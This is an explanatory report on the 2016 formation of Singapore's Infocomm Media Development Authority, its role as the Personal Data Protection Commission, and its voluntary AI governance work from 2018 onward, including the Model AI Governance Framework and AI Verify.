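# Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority: its formation in 2016 and its turn to AI governance

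## How two regulators became one in 2016

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the public body that regulates and promotes telecommunications and media in Singapore. It licenses telephone companies and broadcasters, classifies films, runs training and support schemes for technology and media firms and, as the Personal Data Protection Commission, administers the country's data protection law. "Infocomm" is the Singapore government's word for computing and telecommunications taken together. The government formed IMDA on 1 October 2016 by merging part of the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA) with all of the Media Development Authority (MDA). Since June 2018 IMDA has also worked on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), which played almost no part in the merger.

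IMDA is a statutory board, a body that Parliament creates by an Act of its own. A chief executive runs it from day to day, and it answers to a minister. IMDA's Act, as quoted in Legal Wires' commentary *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*, allows the authority to own property and to sue and be sued in its own name (section 4), and allows the minister to give it directions (section 8). A separate legal personality does not make a board independent of the government. According to the notes to the accounts in MDA's *Annual Report 2016* (2016), MDA, as a statutory board, was under the control of its ministry and had to follow the policies and instructions of that ministry and of others, such as Finance.

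### IDA and MDA

According to the National Archives of Singapore's *Infocomm Development Authority of Singapore*, the government formed IDA on 1 December 1999 by merging the Telecommunication Authority of Singapore, the telecoms regulator, with the National Computer Board. IDA oversaw telecommunications and information technology, the newer industries growing around them, and the technical side of broadcasting regulation. Leon Perera, an opposition member of parliament, said in a speech published by the Workers' Party (2016) that computerising the civil service had been one of the National Computer Board's core tasks since its formation in 1981. IDA therefore regulated telephone companies, promoted the technology industry, and built and ran computer systems for the government.

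Alden and Schorr (2001), in *The Info-Communications Development Authority (IDA)*, a case study for the International Telecommunication Union, called IDA's mandate "a rare combination" of regulatory duties and industry promotion. They devoted a section to whether promotion and regulation conflict or complement each other, and listed balancing the two among IDA's challenges, along with its separation from political power. They also discussed the chances of a merger with the broadcasting regulator, which happened fifteen years later.

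MDA started work on 1 January 2003, replacing the Singapore Broadcasting Authority, the Singapore Film Commission and the ministry's Films and Publications Department. It listed among its functions licensing media services, setting content standards and preventing the misuse of market power. It had to keep out content that went against "public interest or order, or national harmony", or that offended good taste. It also had to encourage the growth of the media industries it regulated. In the year to March 2016, MDA took S$28.3 million in broadcast licence fees and spent S$19.4 million on promoting the industry, with government grants covering most of its other costs. Over the following six months, it classified 2,800 films and 120 video games, investigated 21 breaches of content rules, and worked with HBO Asia and FOX Networks Group on productions made by Singapore companies.

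Each agency was already both a regulator and a promoter before the merger combined them.

### Convergence, and the plan behind the merger

The government merged IDA and MDA because telecommunications, computing and media were converging into the same networks, firms and services. IMDA (2016), in its account of the announcement, gives the government's example of a business that sold telecoms and media services in one bundle. The business had to work with both agencies to bring the bundle to market. After the merger it would deal with one agency and could plan more easily.

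The minister for communications and information, Yaacob Ibrahim, gave a second reason for the merger, as Tham (2016) reported in the *Straits Times* article *New entity IMDA will also deepen regulatory capabilities for converged sector*. Companies were now offering the same programmes on television sets, laptops and phones, and he asked how the government could apply "the same set of rules" across these screens. At the time, local distributors such as Singtel and StarHub worked under far stricter rules than overseas services such as Netflix, iTunes and Google Play. The government had been reviewing the laws since 2012 but had not yet decided whether the two local firms should need only one licence, or whether Netflix should need one at all.

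Merging the two offices could spare firms the second set of meetings, but treating a television channel and a streaming service equally would require changes to the Broadcasting Act, the Telecommunications Act and the Films Act. In January 2016 the government was promising only to look into those changes. The companies that Tham interviewed still welcomed the merger. Singtel's chief executive expected "a consistent regulatory framework" from it, and StarHub's chief executive said that a clear line between the two sectors was no longer possible. Both firms stood to gain if the rules for their foreign competitors moved closer to their own, and Tham quoted none of those competitors.

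The policy behind the merger was Infocomm Media 2025, a ten-year plan and the first to cover both sectors. At its launch on 11 August 2015, Yaacob Ibrahim said he had set up the planning committee in 2013 because infocomm and media technology were converging (*Speech by Dr Yaacob Ibrahim, Minister for Communications and Information*, 2015). The plan was mostly about growth, covering infrastructure, skills, research, a national network of sensors, and storytelling for local film-makers. Once the government had one plan for both industries, having two agencies carry it out looked awkward. The minister said a single agency in charge of the plan would give industry partners "greater clarity" (Marketing-Interactive, *A new GovTech body created as traditional and digital media merges*).

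### The announcement and the split in IDA

Yaacob announced the restructuring on 18 January 2016, at a forum on the internet of things. Tan (2016) noted in *New stat boards* that the news had leaked on Reddit two days earlier. Other accounts date the announcement to 15 January, when the President opened the parliamentary session, or to 21 January, when the ministry repeated its plans in an addendum to his address (Malay Mail, 2016).

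The two old bodies were to be reorganised into two new ones. IMDA would take over all of MDA and the parts of IDA that regulated and promoted industry, and would deal with companies and the public. The Government Chief Information Office, the part of IDA that served the government's own computing needs, would become the core of a separate statutory board. The minister first called this board the Government Technology Organisation, but it opened as the Government Technology Agency, or GovTech. According to lawyers at Drew & Napier, writing for Conventus Law (2016), the functions transferred to it included the supply of computer systems to more than 90 government agencies, the setting of technology standards within the public sector, and the three-year plans agencies used to coordinate their purchases.

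The ministry reorganised the staff of IDA and MDA along the new lines from 1 April 2016, without waiting for legislation to replace the two agencies. The board list in MDA's last annual report shows that in September 2016 Gabriel Lim was chief executive of MDA, chief executive designate of IMDA and co-managing director of IDA. Jacqueline Poh, IDA's other managing director and the future head of GovTech, sat on MDA's board.

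### The debate of 16 August 2016

The two bills reached their second reading on the same day. Png Eng Huat, the opposition Workers' Party member for Hougang, spoke in support of the IMDA bill. In the text published by the Workers' Party (2016), he agreed that the country had to seize the opportunities of the digital economy and asked for regulation "with a light touch". He observed that IMDA would have both regulatory and promotional functions, and that how it carried them out would depend on whom the minister appointed as members. The bill allowed the minister to choose industry practitioners. Png wanted him to do so in earnest, and named publishing, film and video production, and online news as trades that should have a part in regulatory decisions.

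MDA's board already included some industry people, among them executives of Disney, FremantleMedia and PCCW's pay-television business. Most came from large international companies, which may be why Png singled out the trades he did. His remedy has a drawback that he did not discuss. Practitioners know the business better than civil servants do, but they also bring the interests of the regulated firms into the regulator's decisions. His other points concerned whether funding for local content would change under the larger agency, and whether IMDA could help bring events such as the Olympics to local screens. He raised them three days after Singaporeans had nearly missed the live broadcast of their first Olympic gold medal.

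The House agreed to all 102 clauses of the IMDA bill without amendment, then passed the GovTech bill, also without amendment (Parliament of Singapore, 2016). The minister kept the power to choose members.

Government officials presented the double role as an advantage rather than a problem. In January the minister had described "a converged regulator and promoter" as the aim. In the Public Service Division's interview *Sharpening Singapore's Digital Edge, Powered by Partnership* (2018), Tan Kiat How, by then IMDA's chief executive, argued that being both developer and regulator of media and infocomm let the agency see every side of the sector and offer firms a smoother service. That is a real advantage, though the claim comes from the agency's own head, and it does not address the concern Alden and Schorr raised in 2001 that an agency responsible for an industry's growth has a reason to regulate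 it leniently.

### What the Act changed

The government launched IMDA on 30 September 2016 before 700 guests at a film studio. Tan (2016), in *It's happening*, reported that the new agency had 850 staff and three arms, for industry development, regulation and community outreach. The authority came into legal existence the next day, when the *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016* took effect, apart from three provisions that followed on 2 October (Singapore Statutes Online, 2016). The Act's stated purpose is to establish the authority and to provide for competition and consumer protection in the media industry.

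Little changed for licensed companies on the day IMDA was formed. Section 91 of the Act, as quoted by Legal Wires, kept in force every licence, code of practice and direction that MDA had issued, and those that IDA had issued under the functions that passed to IMDA. IMDA therefore took over two sets of rules, and in May 2026 Tan (2026), in *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading*, was still asking Parliament to align the media framework with the one for telecoms.

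Section 5(1) lists the authority's functions. Legal Wires quotes fourteen, some of them shortened, from a version of the Act later than 2016. Four are regulatory. IMDA is to regulate telecommunication systems, media services and domain names, and to maintain fair market conduct and effective competition. A larger group requires it to promote the industry's efficiency and competitiveness, the use of the internet, electronic commerce and, more widely, information technology, research and development, and standards of training. IMDA is also to promote self-regulation by industry "where suitable", a function that is partly regulatory and partly promotional. Its advisory functions are to advise the government, represent Singapore's interests abroad and provide consultancy services. The last item covers any function that another Act may confer.

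Some of IMDA's duties came from the old agencies almost unchanged. Png quoted from the bill a duty to facilitate "an adequate range of media services" in the public interest, and MDA's final accounts list a function in nearly the same words.

None of the fourteen functions, as Legal Wires quotes them, mentions AI. Several are broad enough to cover it, especially promoting information technology, encouraging self-regulation and the duty to advise the government. Section 6 also lets the authority do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to carry out its functions. But the only regulatory functions listed cover telecommunication systems and media services, not AI as such.

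By IMDA's account, when the minister announced the merger he expected the new government technology body to help public agencies make use of "robotics, artificial intelligence, Internet of Things and Big Data". He saw AI as a tool for better public services and assigned the work to the engineers who were leaving IDA for the new body. The programme that IMDA (2016) set out at its own launch in September promised virtual-reality social studies lessons, better-timed deliveries to shopping malls, sensors for building maintenance and tablets for poor households, but did not mention AI.

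## How IMDA became the data protection commission

IMDA became Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) on the day it was formed, through an amendment to the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA). As the PDPC, it published a discussion paper on AI in 2018.

### What the PDPA requires

The PDPA governs how private organisations handle information about identifiable people. The *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) normally requires an organisation to tell people why it wants their data and obtain their consent, though there are long lists of exceptions. The organisation must let people see and correct their data. It must also keep the data accurate and secure, limit how long it holds the data, and protect any data it sends abroad. The Act also created a Do Not Call registry for people who do not want telemarketing calls and messages. Public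 agencies are exempt from the data protection rules.

Section 3 of the Act recognises both the right of individuals to protect their data and the need of organisations to use data for purposes that a reasonable person would find appropriate. Any body administering the Act would therefore have to weigh business needs against privacy, whether or not it also promoted an industry.

Parliament passed the Act in October 2012, and it took effect in stages. The commission opened on 2 January 2013, the main Do Not Call duties began a year later, and the data protection rules followed on 2 July 2014.

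### A commission of IDA officials

The original Act set up the PDPC as a separate body. The Act's long title, which WILMap's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* reproduces, included the words "to establish the Personal Data Protection Commission". The law firm Hunton's *Singapore Parliament Passes Personal Data Protection Act* described the PDPC as a new agency that could investigate organisations, order them to stop using data or to destroy it, and impose penalties of up to S$1 million.

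The new commission depended on IDA from the start. The Ministry of Communications and Information announced in *Commission and Advisory Committee to Administer and Advise on Personal Data Protection* (2012) that IDA would support the commission, and all six of the first members were IDA officials. The chairman, Leong Keng Thai, was IDA's deputy chief executive and its director-general of telecoms and post. The other members worked on telecoms policy, competition, licensing and the government's computer systems. One of them, Amos Tan, was already IDA's director for data protection.

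The outsiders sat on a separate advisory committee of eight. Its chairwoman, Liew Woon Yin, had run the national intellectual property office. Its members included the heads of the Singapore Business Federation and the Consumers Association of Singapore, as well as the dean of law at the National University of Singapore. The commission could consult the committee but did not have to follow its advice.

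Little had changed by 2016. The PDPC's *Annual Report 2015/16* lists five commission members. Four, including Leong, held IDA posts, and the fifth, Yeong Zee Kin, was the PDPC's own assistant chief executive. The commission also used IDA's programmes to reach the public, including a bus that toured schools and an annual technology fair for older people. In staff and daily work, the PDPC was close to being part of IDA well before it legally joined IDA's successor.

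### What the law changed in October 2016

Since 1 October 2016, section 5 of the PDPA has designated IMDA as the PDPC and made the PDPC responsible for administering the Act. The amendment that made this change also removed from the Act's long title the words about establishing a commission. A further provision dissolved the old commission on 2 October. The PDPC is now a role that IMDA holds rather than a separate body, so when the PDPC fines a company, IMDA is the legal person that imposes the fine. LawPlayer's copy of the section, *Personal Data Protection Act 2012 s 5*, still has the 2016 wording.

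Everyday descriptions of how the PDPC relates to IMDA are less precise. Koh and Tan (2016), in *Singapore restructures media, telecommunications and personal data regulators; digital business to benefit*, wrote that the PDPC would come under IMDA's "oversight", which suggests two bodies. IMDA's web page *Personal Data Protection* describes the PDPC as part of IMDA, which is more accurate and fits the way the office works, with its own name, website and staff.

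After the handover, the old commission's decisions, directions and guidelines stayed valid, and IMDA could finish whatever the commission had begun. Documents that the old chairman had signed now counted as signed by IMDA's chief executive.

Section 8 sets out how one agency can hold this role alongside its others. IMDA, acting as the PDPC, may appoint a Commissioner for Personal Data Protection, along with deputies, assistants and inspectors, from among public officers and its own employees. It can then delegate powers to the Commissioner under section 38 of its own Act. The Commissioner must exercise a delegated power in his own name. IMDA must announce the delegation in the Gazette, the government's official journal, and must not exercise the power itself while the delegation lasts.

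The last condition gives the Commissioner some protection, since the rest of IMDA cannot decide a case that it has delegated. But the protection is limited, because IMDA chooses the Commissioner and section 8 sets no fixed term or grounds for removal. The PDPC also needs the minister's approval to make regulations or to exempt an organisation from the Act, and the minister can give IMDA directions under IMDA's own Act.

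### The reasons for the move, and the question of independence

The government's first reason was consistent policy. According to the Drew & Napier lawyers writing for Conventus Law, the minister said that bringing the PDPC into IMDA would produce "better policy synergy". He also wanted the public to stay confident in how companies used personal data, which they increasingly treated as a competitive advantage. In his chairman's message for 2015/16, Leong wrote that the PDPC would continue to regulate all sectors from inside IMDA, so that data protection rules and the government's data policies would be "in sync". He linked this to Smart Nation, the government's programme for using digital technology nationwide, which he thought would need public trust.

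Koh and Tan, who advise technology and media companies, expected those companies to benefit from having one agency regulate data protection, telecoms and media. None of these reasons strictly required a merger, since two agencies can coordinate their policies. The PDPA does not bind public agencies, so aligning it with government policy, as Leong wished, meant aligning rules for companies with plans for the state's own data.

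The objection is that a data protection authority should be independent of the government and of the interests it regulates. Privacy Laws & Business, a privacy publisher and consultancy, raised the lack of independence from the government in slides from 2019, which called the PDPC "a government authority, not an independent DPA" (data protection authority). The slides listed six PDPC members from IDA, although both IDA and the old commission had ceased to exist three years earlier. They also called the PDPC a branch of a government department, although IMDA is a statutory board. These mistakes do little to weaken the objection, because the 2016 change had removed even the formal separation that the old commission had.

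IMDA also has a statutory duty to promote information technology and electronic commerce, both of which depend on personal data, while as the PDPC it has to penalise companies that misuse such data. Alden and Schorr had raised this difficulty about IDA. Png Eng Huat touched on it in the debate on the IMDA bill, but he did not mention data protection in the speech as the Workers' Party published it.

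Regulatory independence matters more in Singapore than it might elsewhere, because people there have few other ways to enforce their privacy. According to Privacy Laws & Business, almost all privacy protection in the country depends on the PDPA. Individuals can sue for compensation, but only after any appeal against the PDPC's decision has ended, and they risk having to pay the other side's costs. According to the slides, there were no known cases of anyone doing so.

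The closest thing to an official answer came in 2020, when Parliament debated amendments that widened the PDPC's powers and members asked whether it would use them properly. Iswaran (2020), in *Closing Speech by Minister S Iswaran at 2nd Reading*, replied that the PDPC would act proportionately and that organisations could appeal to the Data Protection Appeal Panel and then to the courts. Appeals are a real check on a particular decision, but they do much less about the choices that a promotional agency might make leniently, such as which complaints to pursue or how generously to read an exception.

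Iswaran, then the minister responsible, acknowledged "an inherent tension" between protecting consumers and supporting businesses' use of data, and presented the bill as a balance between them. Denise Wong, who became Commissioner in April 2026, said in an interview, "I don't really see it as needing to balance" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator*). In her view, data protection and responsible data use go together. That may often be true, but a regulator's independence is tested when the two conflict.

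The PDPC does not appear to have enforced the law less actively inside IMDA. Iswaran reported that in 2019 it investigated 185 cases and ordered 39 organisations to pay a total of S$1.7 million. The two largest penalties were S$750,000 for IHiS, a technology provider, and S$250,000 for SingHealth, a hospital group, over a breach that affected 1.5 million people. Privacy Laws & Business, which had doubts about the PDPC's independence, counted these as the highest data protection fines in Asia outside Korea and described the PDPC's powers as strong. But most of the cases on its list for that year were security failures, and even a regulator that wants companies to use more data has good reason to be strict about security. The harder test is how much use of data the rules permit, and the 2020 amendments gave companies new grounds for using data without asking for consent, including to improve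 their own products.

### Decisions, guides and "accountability"

By the time it joined IMDA, the PDPC routinely gave a great deal of advice and imposed a modest number of penalties. It began publishing its enforcement decisions in April 2016, naming the organisations and explaining its reasoning so that others could learn from the cases. By the end of September it had found key lapses at 18 organisations and published 16 decisions. Most of the breaches came from poor computer security.

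The karaoke chain K Box received the largest penalty, S$50,000, after the data of some 317,000 members leaked online. K Box had inadequate data protection policies and had not appointed anyone to oversee compliance, although the Act requires it. The contractor that managed its database paid S$10,000. In a milder case, a contractor for the electronics retailer Challenger sent more than 165,000 customers emails that each contained another customer's details. Challenger corrected the error at once, and both firms received a warning.

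The PDPC published advisory guidelines for companies on how it would interpret the Act, with separate versions for five sectors, including healthcare and telecommunications. It also published practical guides to tasks such as handling a data breach, building a website or disposing of paper records. It offered sample contract clauses, ran briefings with trade associations and arranged basic legal advice for small firms through the Law Society. From August 2016, small firms could apply for a government grant covering up to 70 per cent of the cost of improving their data protection.

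Leong explained the purpose of all this under the heading "From Compliance to Accountability". A company with a compliance mindset looks up the rules and tries not to break them. Yeong complained that some companies did not do even that, and took the law seriously only after "a lesson has been learned". Under the accountability approach, a company takes responsibility for the data it holds. It works out in advance what could go wrong, puts safeguards in place, and can show others what it has done. Leong recommended "Data Protection by Design", which means building safeguards into a system from the beginning. The PDPC's seminar in July 2016 covered privacy impact assessments, structured reviews of the risks a project poses to people's data.

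In the PDPC's survey figures, compliance was lowest, at 45.5 per cent, for the "openness obligation", the duty to have data protection policies and tell people about them. This is also the duty closest to accountability.

In 2016 accountability was mainly something the PDPC encouraged. In *Opening Speech by Minister S Iswaran at 2nd Reading*, Iswaran (2020) told Parliament that the principle was only implied in sections 11 and 12 of the Act, and that the amendments would state it outright. The amendments also attached specific duties to it. A company that wanted to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent would first have to assess the risks to individuals, reduce them where it could, and satisfy itself that the benefits outweighed any remaining harm. This gave companies more freedom to use data, but they had to justify that use in a written assessment, which the PDPC could ask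 to see.

### Why the method could extend to AI

The PDPA already applied to some uses of AI, because companies must follow it when they train or run a system on personal data. In the 2015/16 report, one member of the PDPC's advisory committee expected that big data, connected devices and biometrics might force "a rethink of the way core data protection principles work", including how companies obtain consent. IMDA's website now lists guidance on AI governance for private organisations among the PDPC's tasks.

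We can infer that accountability suited AI because regulators often don't know which uses of a new technology are harmful, and so can't write detailed rules for it. They can act earlier by asking companies to assess their own risks, choose safeguards and keep a record. The PDPC had spent three years producing guidance of this kind and had worked with at least 67 trade associations, chambers of commerce and professional bodies to spread it. Extending the approach to AI would have required new content, but not a new way to produce or distribute it.

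The PDPC had less legal backing for its advice on AI than for its guides on personal data. A company that ignored those guides risked an investigation and a fine of up to S$1 million, because the PDPA imposed the underlying duties. The functions listed in section 6 of the Act concern data protection and do not mention AI, although the minister can assign others by order. A company that ignored advice about an AI system would not have broken the PDPA if the system used no personal data.

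## How AI governance became part of IMDA's work, 2018 to 2020

On 5 June 2018 S. Iswaran, then minister for communications and information, opened Innovfest Unbound, a technology conference in Singapore, and announced three AI governance initiatives. The government would appoint an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, the PDPC was publishing a discussion paper that day, and Singapore Management University (SMU) would run a five-year research programme. IMDA's existing functions were broad enough to cover this work without a new law.

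### Three linked initiatives

According to IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), a press fact sheet, the PDPC's paper would give the council a starting point for its discussions. The council would gather the views of companies, investors and consumer advocates and help the government write guidance. The university's research would support the council and inform the wider debate.

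SMU received S$4.5 million for the programme from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government research funder (SMU, 2018). Universities could apply from January, so planning began well before the minister's speech. One aim of the grant was to make Singapore "a global thought leader" in AI and data policy. SMU opened its Centre for AI and Data Governance on 24 September 2018. The PDPC later named the centre as a place to study questions its own guidance left out, such as legal liability and AI's effects on jobs.

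Slides published by the ASEAN Law Association (2019) show IMDA on the programme's executive committee, so the agency helped oversee research it was also paying for. The slides also list a fourth element, a roundtable where sector regulators and public agencies would agree on common principles and coordinate "sectoral regulations where necessary". The government therefore allowed for binding rules, but expected them to come sector by sector.

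Finance was the first sector to act. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks and insurers, announced on 2 April 2018 that it had set up a committee on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). The committee was to write a guide for financial firms on using AI and data analytics. MAS was already working closely with IMDA, and it then helped the PDPC develop its discussion paper, which the committee used in its work. MAS published the resulting FEAT Principles on 12 November 2018, ten weeks before the PDPC published its guidance for all sectors.

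### The discussion paper

The PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) offered a "preliminary analysis" of how companies might develop and use AI responsibly. The PDPC took up the subject because AI in a services economy would probably process personal data. But the framework it proposed covered commercial AI in general, and the PDPC hoped that industries would turn it into their own voluntary codes.

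The paper's first principle was that decisions made by AI, or with its help, should be explainable, transparent and fair. A company should be able to explain a decision in non-technical terms, tell customers when and how it uses AI in decisions about them, and guard against unintentional discrimination. The second principle was that AI systems should be human-centric, meaning designers should put the individual customer first. Decisions should avoid or minimise foreseeable physical, psychological, emotional or economic harm.

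The PDPC then set out four stages for putting the principles into practice, extending to AI the accountability approach it already used for personal data. In the first stage, a company would set its objectives. It should be able to explain how its system works or, if it cannot, as with some neural networks, at least verify that the system performs as expected. It should also know where its data came from. In the second stage, the company would choose its internal controls, such as assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping an audit trail. The third stage dealt with customers, who might need an explanation, a way to opt out or a review of a decision. In the last stage, the company would decide how much to automate, based on the likelihood and severity of harm to the customer.

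In the PDPC's illustration of the last stage, a company that finds harm both likely and severe may decide that a human should make the final decision, with the AI only suggesting options. The PDPC added that, because the decision would then not be automated, the company might see no need to give customers much information about its internal processes. This reasoning has a weakness, because a person who relies on a system's suggestions may accept them without question, and the customers at greatest risk would then get less information than others. In the later Model Framework, the PDPC advised companies to explain high-impact decisions in plain language, but it still held that a decision already reviewed by a human was no different from one made without AI.

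The PDPC thanked many government bodies for their comments, along with technology companies including Amazon Web Services, Facebook and Microsoft, but it listed no consumer groups.

### The Advisory Council

The minister appointed V.K. Rajah, a former attorney-general, as the council's first chairman. The council was to help the government develop ethics standards and publish guidelines and codes of practice "for the voluntary adoption by the industry". It would also talk to companies' ethics boards, consult consumer advocates, and encourage investors to consider ethics before putting money into AI businesses.

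Iswaran announced the full membership on 30 August 2018. IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists eleven people, including Rajah. Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Social Credits and Parrot Social had one seat each. Piyush Gupta, the chief executive of the bank DBS, also joined, along with an investor from the state-owned Temasek and another from the venture capital firm Jungle Ventures. The other two members were Chan Heng Chee, who chaired a university centre on cities, and Peter Ho, who chaired the steering committee of the National Supercomputing Centre.

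IMDA said the members included "advocates of social and consumer interests", but did not say which ones. Eight of the eleven worked for companies, and none was listed as representing a consumer organisation. The PDPC's 2012 advisory committee, by contrast, had included the head of the Consumers Association of Singapore. Singapore officials later called the council "industry-led" in *Singapore's model framework balances innovation and trust in AI*, a post on the OECD's website.

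Giving companies so many seats was defensible because they knew how AI systems worked in practice, voluntary guidance has little effect if the companies it is meant for find it unworkable, and the council could only advise. But the members' employers sold or used AI, so they had an interest in guidance that required little of them. Guidance they helped write could also become the accepted standard of responsible conduct before consumers had much say in it.

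The council first met on 30 November 2018 and discussed the PDPC's paper. IMDA's *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use* mentions "many suggestions" for improving the draft but does not list them. It also mentions the council's call for wider consultation.

### The Model Framework

Eight weeks later the PDPC published the Model AI Governance Framework, a much longer document based on the paper. The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) gives the release dates as 23 January 2019 for the first edition and 21 January 2020 for the second. Some press reports date the framework to 2020, the year of the second edition. Iswaran launched both editions at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.

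The first edition was a draft for consultation. The PDPC's *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019) invited organisations to try out the measures and send comments by 30 June. According to IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), the discussion paper had identified areas for companies to think about, while the framework recommended specific measures.

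The PDPC kept the paper's two principles in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), though it conceded that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness were impossible. The framework was meant for organisations using AI at scale, not for those whose ordinary office software had gained an AI feature in an update. Its advice covered four areas.

The first area was internal governance. Companies should decide who is responsible for each stage of using AI, train those people, and involve senior management and the board. They could do much of this through their existing risk management. In an example from the second edition, Mastercard sent high-risk AI projects to a council that included its chief data, privacy and information security officers, while low-risk projects went straight to development.

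The second area was the degree of human involvement in decisions. The third, operations management, covered data and models. Companies should record where their data came from, look for bias in it, and use different data to train and test a model. They should try to explain the model's decisions in ways that people find useful, for example by telling a rejected borrower, "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". The second edition gave the example of pymetrics, a firm that assesses job applicants and applies an American test of fairness between groups. Under this test, if its model selects 50 out of 100 men, it must select at least 40 out of 100 equally qualified women.

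The last area was dealing with customers. Companies should say when they use AI, provide a channel for complaints and corrections, and consider letting people opt out. If a fully automated decision materially affects someone, the PDPC thought it reasonable to offer human review on request.

### Matching human involvement to harm

The framework describes three levels of human involvement. With a "human in the loop", the AI makes suggestions and a person decides, as when a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses. With a "human over the loop", a person can adjust the system while it runs, as a driver can change the route on a navigation system. With a "human out of the loop", the system acts alone and nobody can override it.

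To choose between them, a company estimates how probable and how severe the harm from a decision would be, then places the decision on a four-box grid according to whether each is low or high. The PDPC set no numerical thresholds, because what counts as harm varies by sector. For safety-critical systems, it added that a person must be able to take control or, failing that, shut the system down safely.

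The framework's worked example is an online shop that wants AI to recommend food to customers based on their browsing and past purchases. The shop defines harm as recommending products that do not meet a customer's needs. The severity is low because customers still decide what to buy. The probability could be high or low, depending on how well the system works, but with severity this low, the shop can leave the human out of the loop either way.

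The shop is then supposed to review this decision regularly. The PDPC imagined that the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain customers, and advised the shop to adjust the model in view of public concern about diabetes. If the shop had counted damage to health as a harm in the first step, it might have rated the severity higher and kept a person involved. The company makes that choice itself, without needing outside approval. In the second edition, the PDPC kept the example but removed the sugary drinks.

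The first edition's case study also shows that the categories were hard to apply. The framework defines a "human-out-of-the-loop" system as one with no human override. UCARE.AI, which built a system for estimating bills at four private hospitals, described its system that way but also said that it had a manual override.

In the second edition, the PDPC clarified that a human over the loop supervises the system and can take control when something goes wrong. It also listed other factors for companies to consider, including whether the harm could be reversed and whether human involvement was practical. In the same edition, Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing company, explained why it let AI match drivers with passengers without human involvement. It made more than 5,000 matches a minute, too many for people to check, and a poor match seldom put anyone's life at risk. Its reasons did not include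 drivers' earnings, which also depend on who gets which trip.

### The consultation and the second edition

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI sent the consultation a detailed reply, *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019). The group, which included data scientists, academics and members of two charitable networks, supported the framework but pointed out that the PDPC had thanked only companies and trade organisations for their feedback. Three of those companies, DBS, Microsoft and Temasek International, also had people on the Advisory Council. The group asked the PDPC to seek out academics and civil society, and suggested citizens' juries on AI.

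The group also thought the framework was too narrow. Much of it was written for AI that learns from data and makes decisions, which left out rule-based systems and AI that generates content. The second edition did little to change this. Iswaran's foreword mentioned GPT-2, an early text generator, but the PDPC still wrote mostly about decisions and said the framework applied mainly to machine learning. Guidance on generative AI came in a later version.

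Some of the wording became softer. In the first edition, organisations "should include some or all" of a list of internal controls, while in the second they "may wish to consider" them. The PDPC also narrowed the use of algorithm audits, in which experts examine how a model works. In the first edition, an AI supplier could also arrange an audit to help a customer answer a regulator, but in the second, only a regulator could ask for one, as part of an investigation. But the PDPC added advice on robustness and on whether others could reproduce a model's results.

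Two companion documents came out with the second edition. IMDA wrote the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO) with the World Economic Forum, and more than 60 organisations contributed to it. The guide helped companies compare their practices with the framework. The Compendium of Use Cases described how particular companies had applied the framework.

In *Remarks by Minister S Iswaran at the Joint Press Conference*, Iswaran (2020) said that 15 organisations had "taken up or aligned themselves to" the framework. IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020) named DBS, HSBC, Mastercard, Visa and a polytechnic among them. The figure is weak evidence that the framework changed anyone's behaviour, since it could include companies whose practices already matched the framework.

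### Why guidance and not law

According to the June 2018 fact sheet, the government wanted the initiatives to build consumers' trust in AI and make Singapore a hub for developing it. Trust would help with the second aim, because companies would find it easier to sell AI products to people who trusted AI. IMDA said the initiatives would complement its business and talent programmes, which places them close to the promotional side of its work.

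The Non-Profit Working Group on AI objected to this emphasis. It wanted the PDPC to state that companies have a responsibility to avoid harming society, beyond building consumer confidence. The difference matters when a harmful use of AI goes unnoticed, because consumers then don't lose trust in the company.

The main argument against legislation was that rules written too early could hinder or distort the technology, which is why the PDPC wanted "light-touch" governance in 2018. In IMDA's *Transcript of Interview with Minister S Iswaran at the World Economic Forum* (2019), the minister called AI "too new and too nascent to have very firm rules". He expected the government to learn from companies as they used the framework, and said the results might eventually become regulations. Singapore still has no general AI law, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure*,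 though existing laws on matters such as data protection apply to AI.

Iswaran was also asked whether the framework might put companies off Singapore. He replied that it was not a rule and that industry had helped to shape it, so companies should find most of it "well within the bounds" of what they already considered important. That was reassuring for investors, but it suggests that the companies consulted would need to change little to follow the framework. It was probably more useful to firms that had not yet thought about the risks.

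The working group also noted that safeguards take time and money, so a company is less likely to adopt them voluntarily if it believes its competitors are ignoring the framework and rushing to market. A law would bind every company, but the group did not ask for one. It proposed meetings where companies could show each other that they were following the guidance.

The PDPC said that adopting the framework would help companies demonstrate accountable handling of personal data, including under the PDPA, but would not excuse them from complying with any law. Companies had no independent way to prove that they followed the framework. In January 2019 IMDA and the World Economic Forum promised a set of measures that regulators and certification bodies could use to assess companies, and a year later they produced ISAGO, a self-assessment guide for companies. Officials also planned to train and certify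 professionals to carry out independent assessments. These plans dealt mostly with how companies managed their AI. IMDA did not offer a way to test the systems themselves until it launched AI Verify in 2022.

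## From guidance to testing under a renamed ministry, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022 IMDA launched AI Verify, which let companies test an AI system itself as well as how they managed it. Its software tested, for instance, whether a model made more mistakes about one group of people than another, or whether small changes to the input disrupted its results. For matters that software cannot measure, such as who supervised the system, the company completed a list of process checks and supplied documents as evidence. The company carried out the whole assessment itself and could show the resulting report to customers.

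IMDA set no pass mark. A bank could measure how much its model's error rates differed between men and women, but had to decide for itself how large a difference was acceptable. The first version worked only on models that sort things into classes or predict numbers, so it could not test a chatbot.

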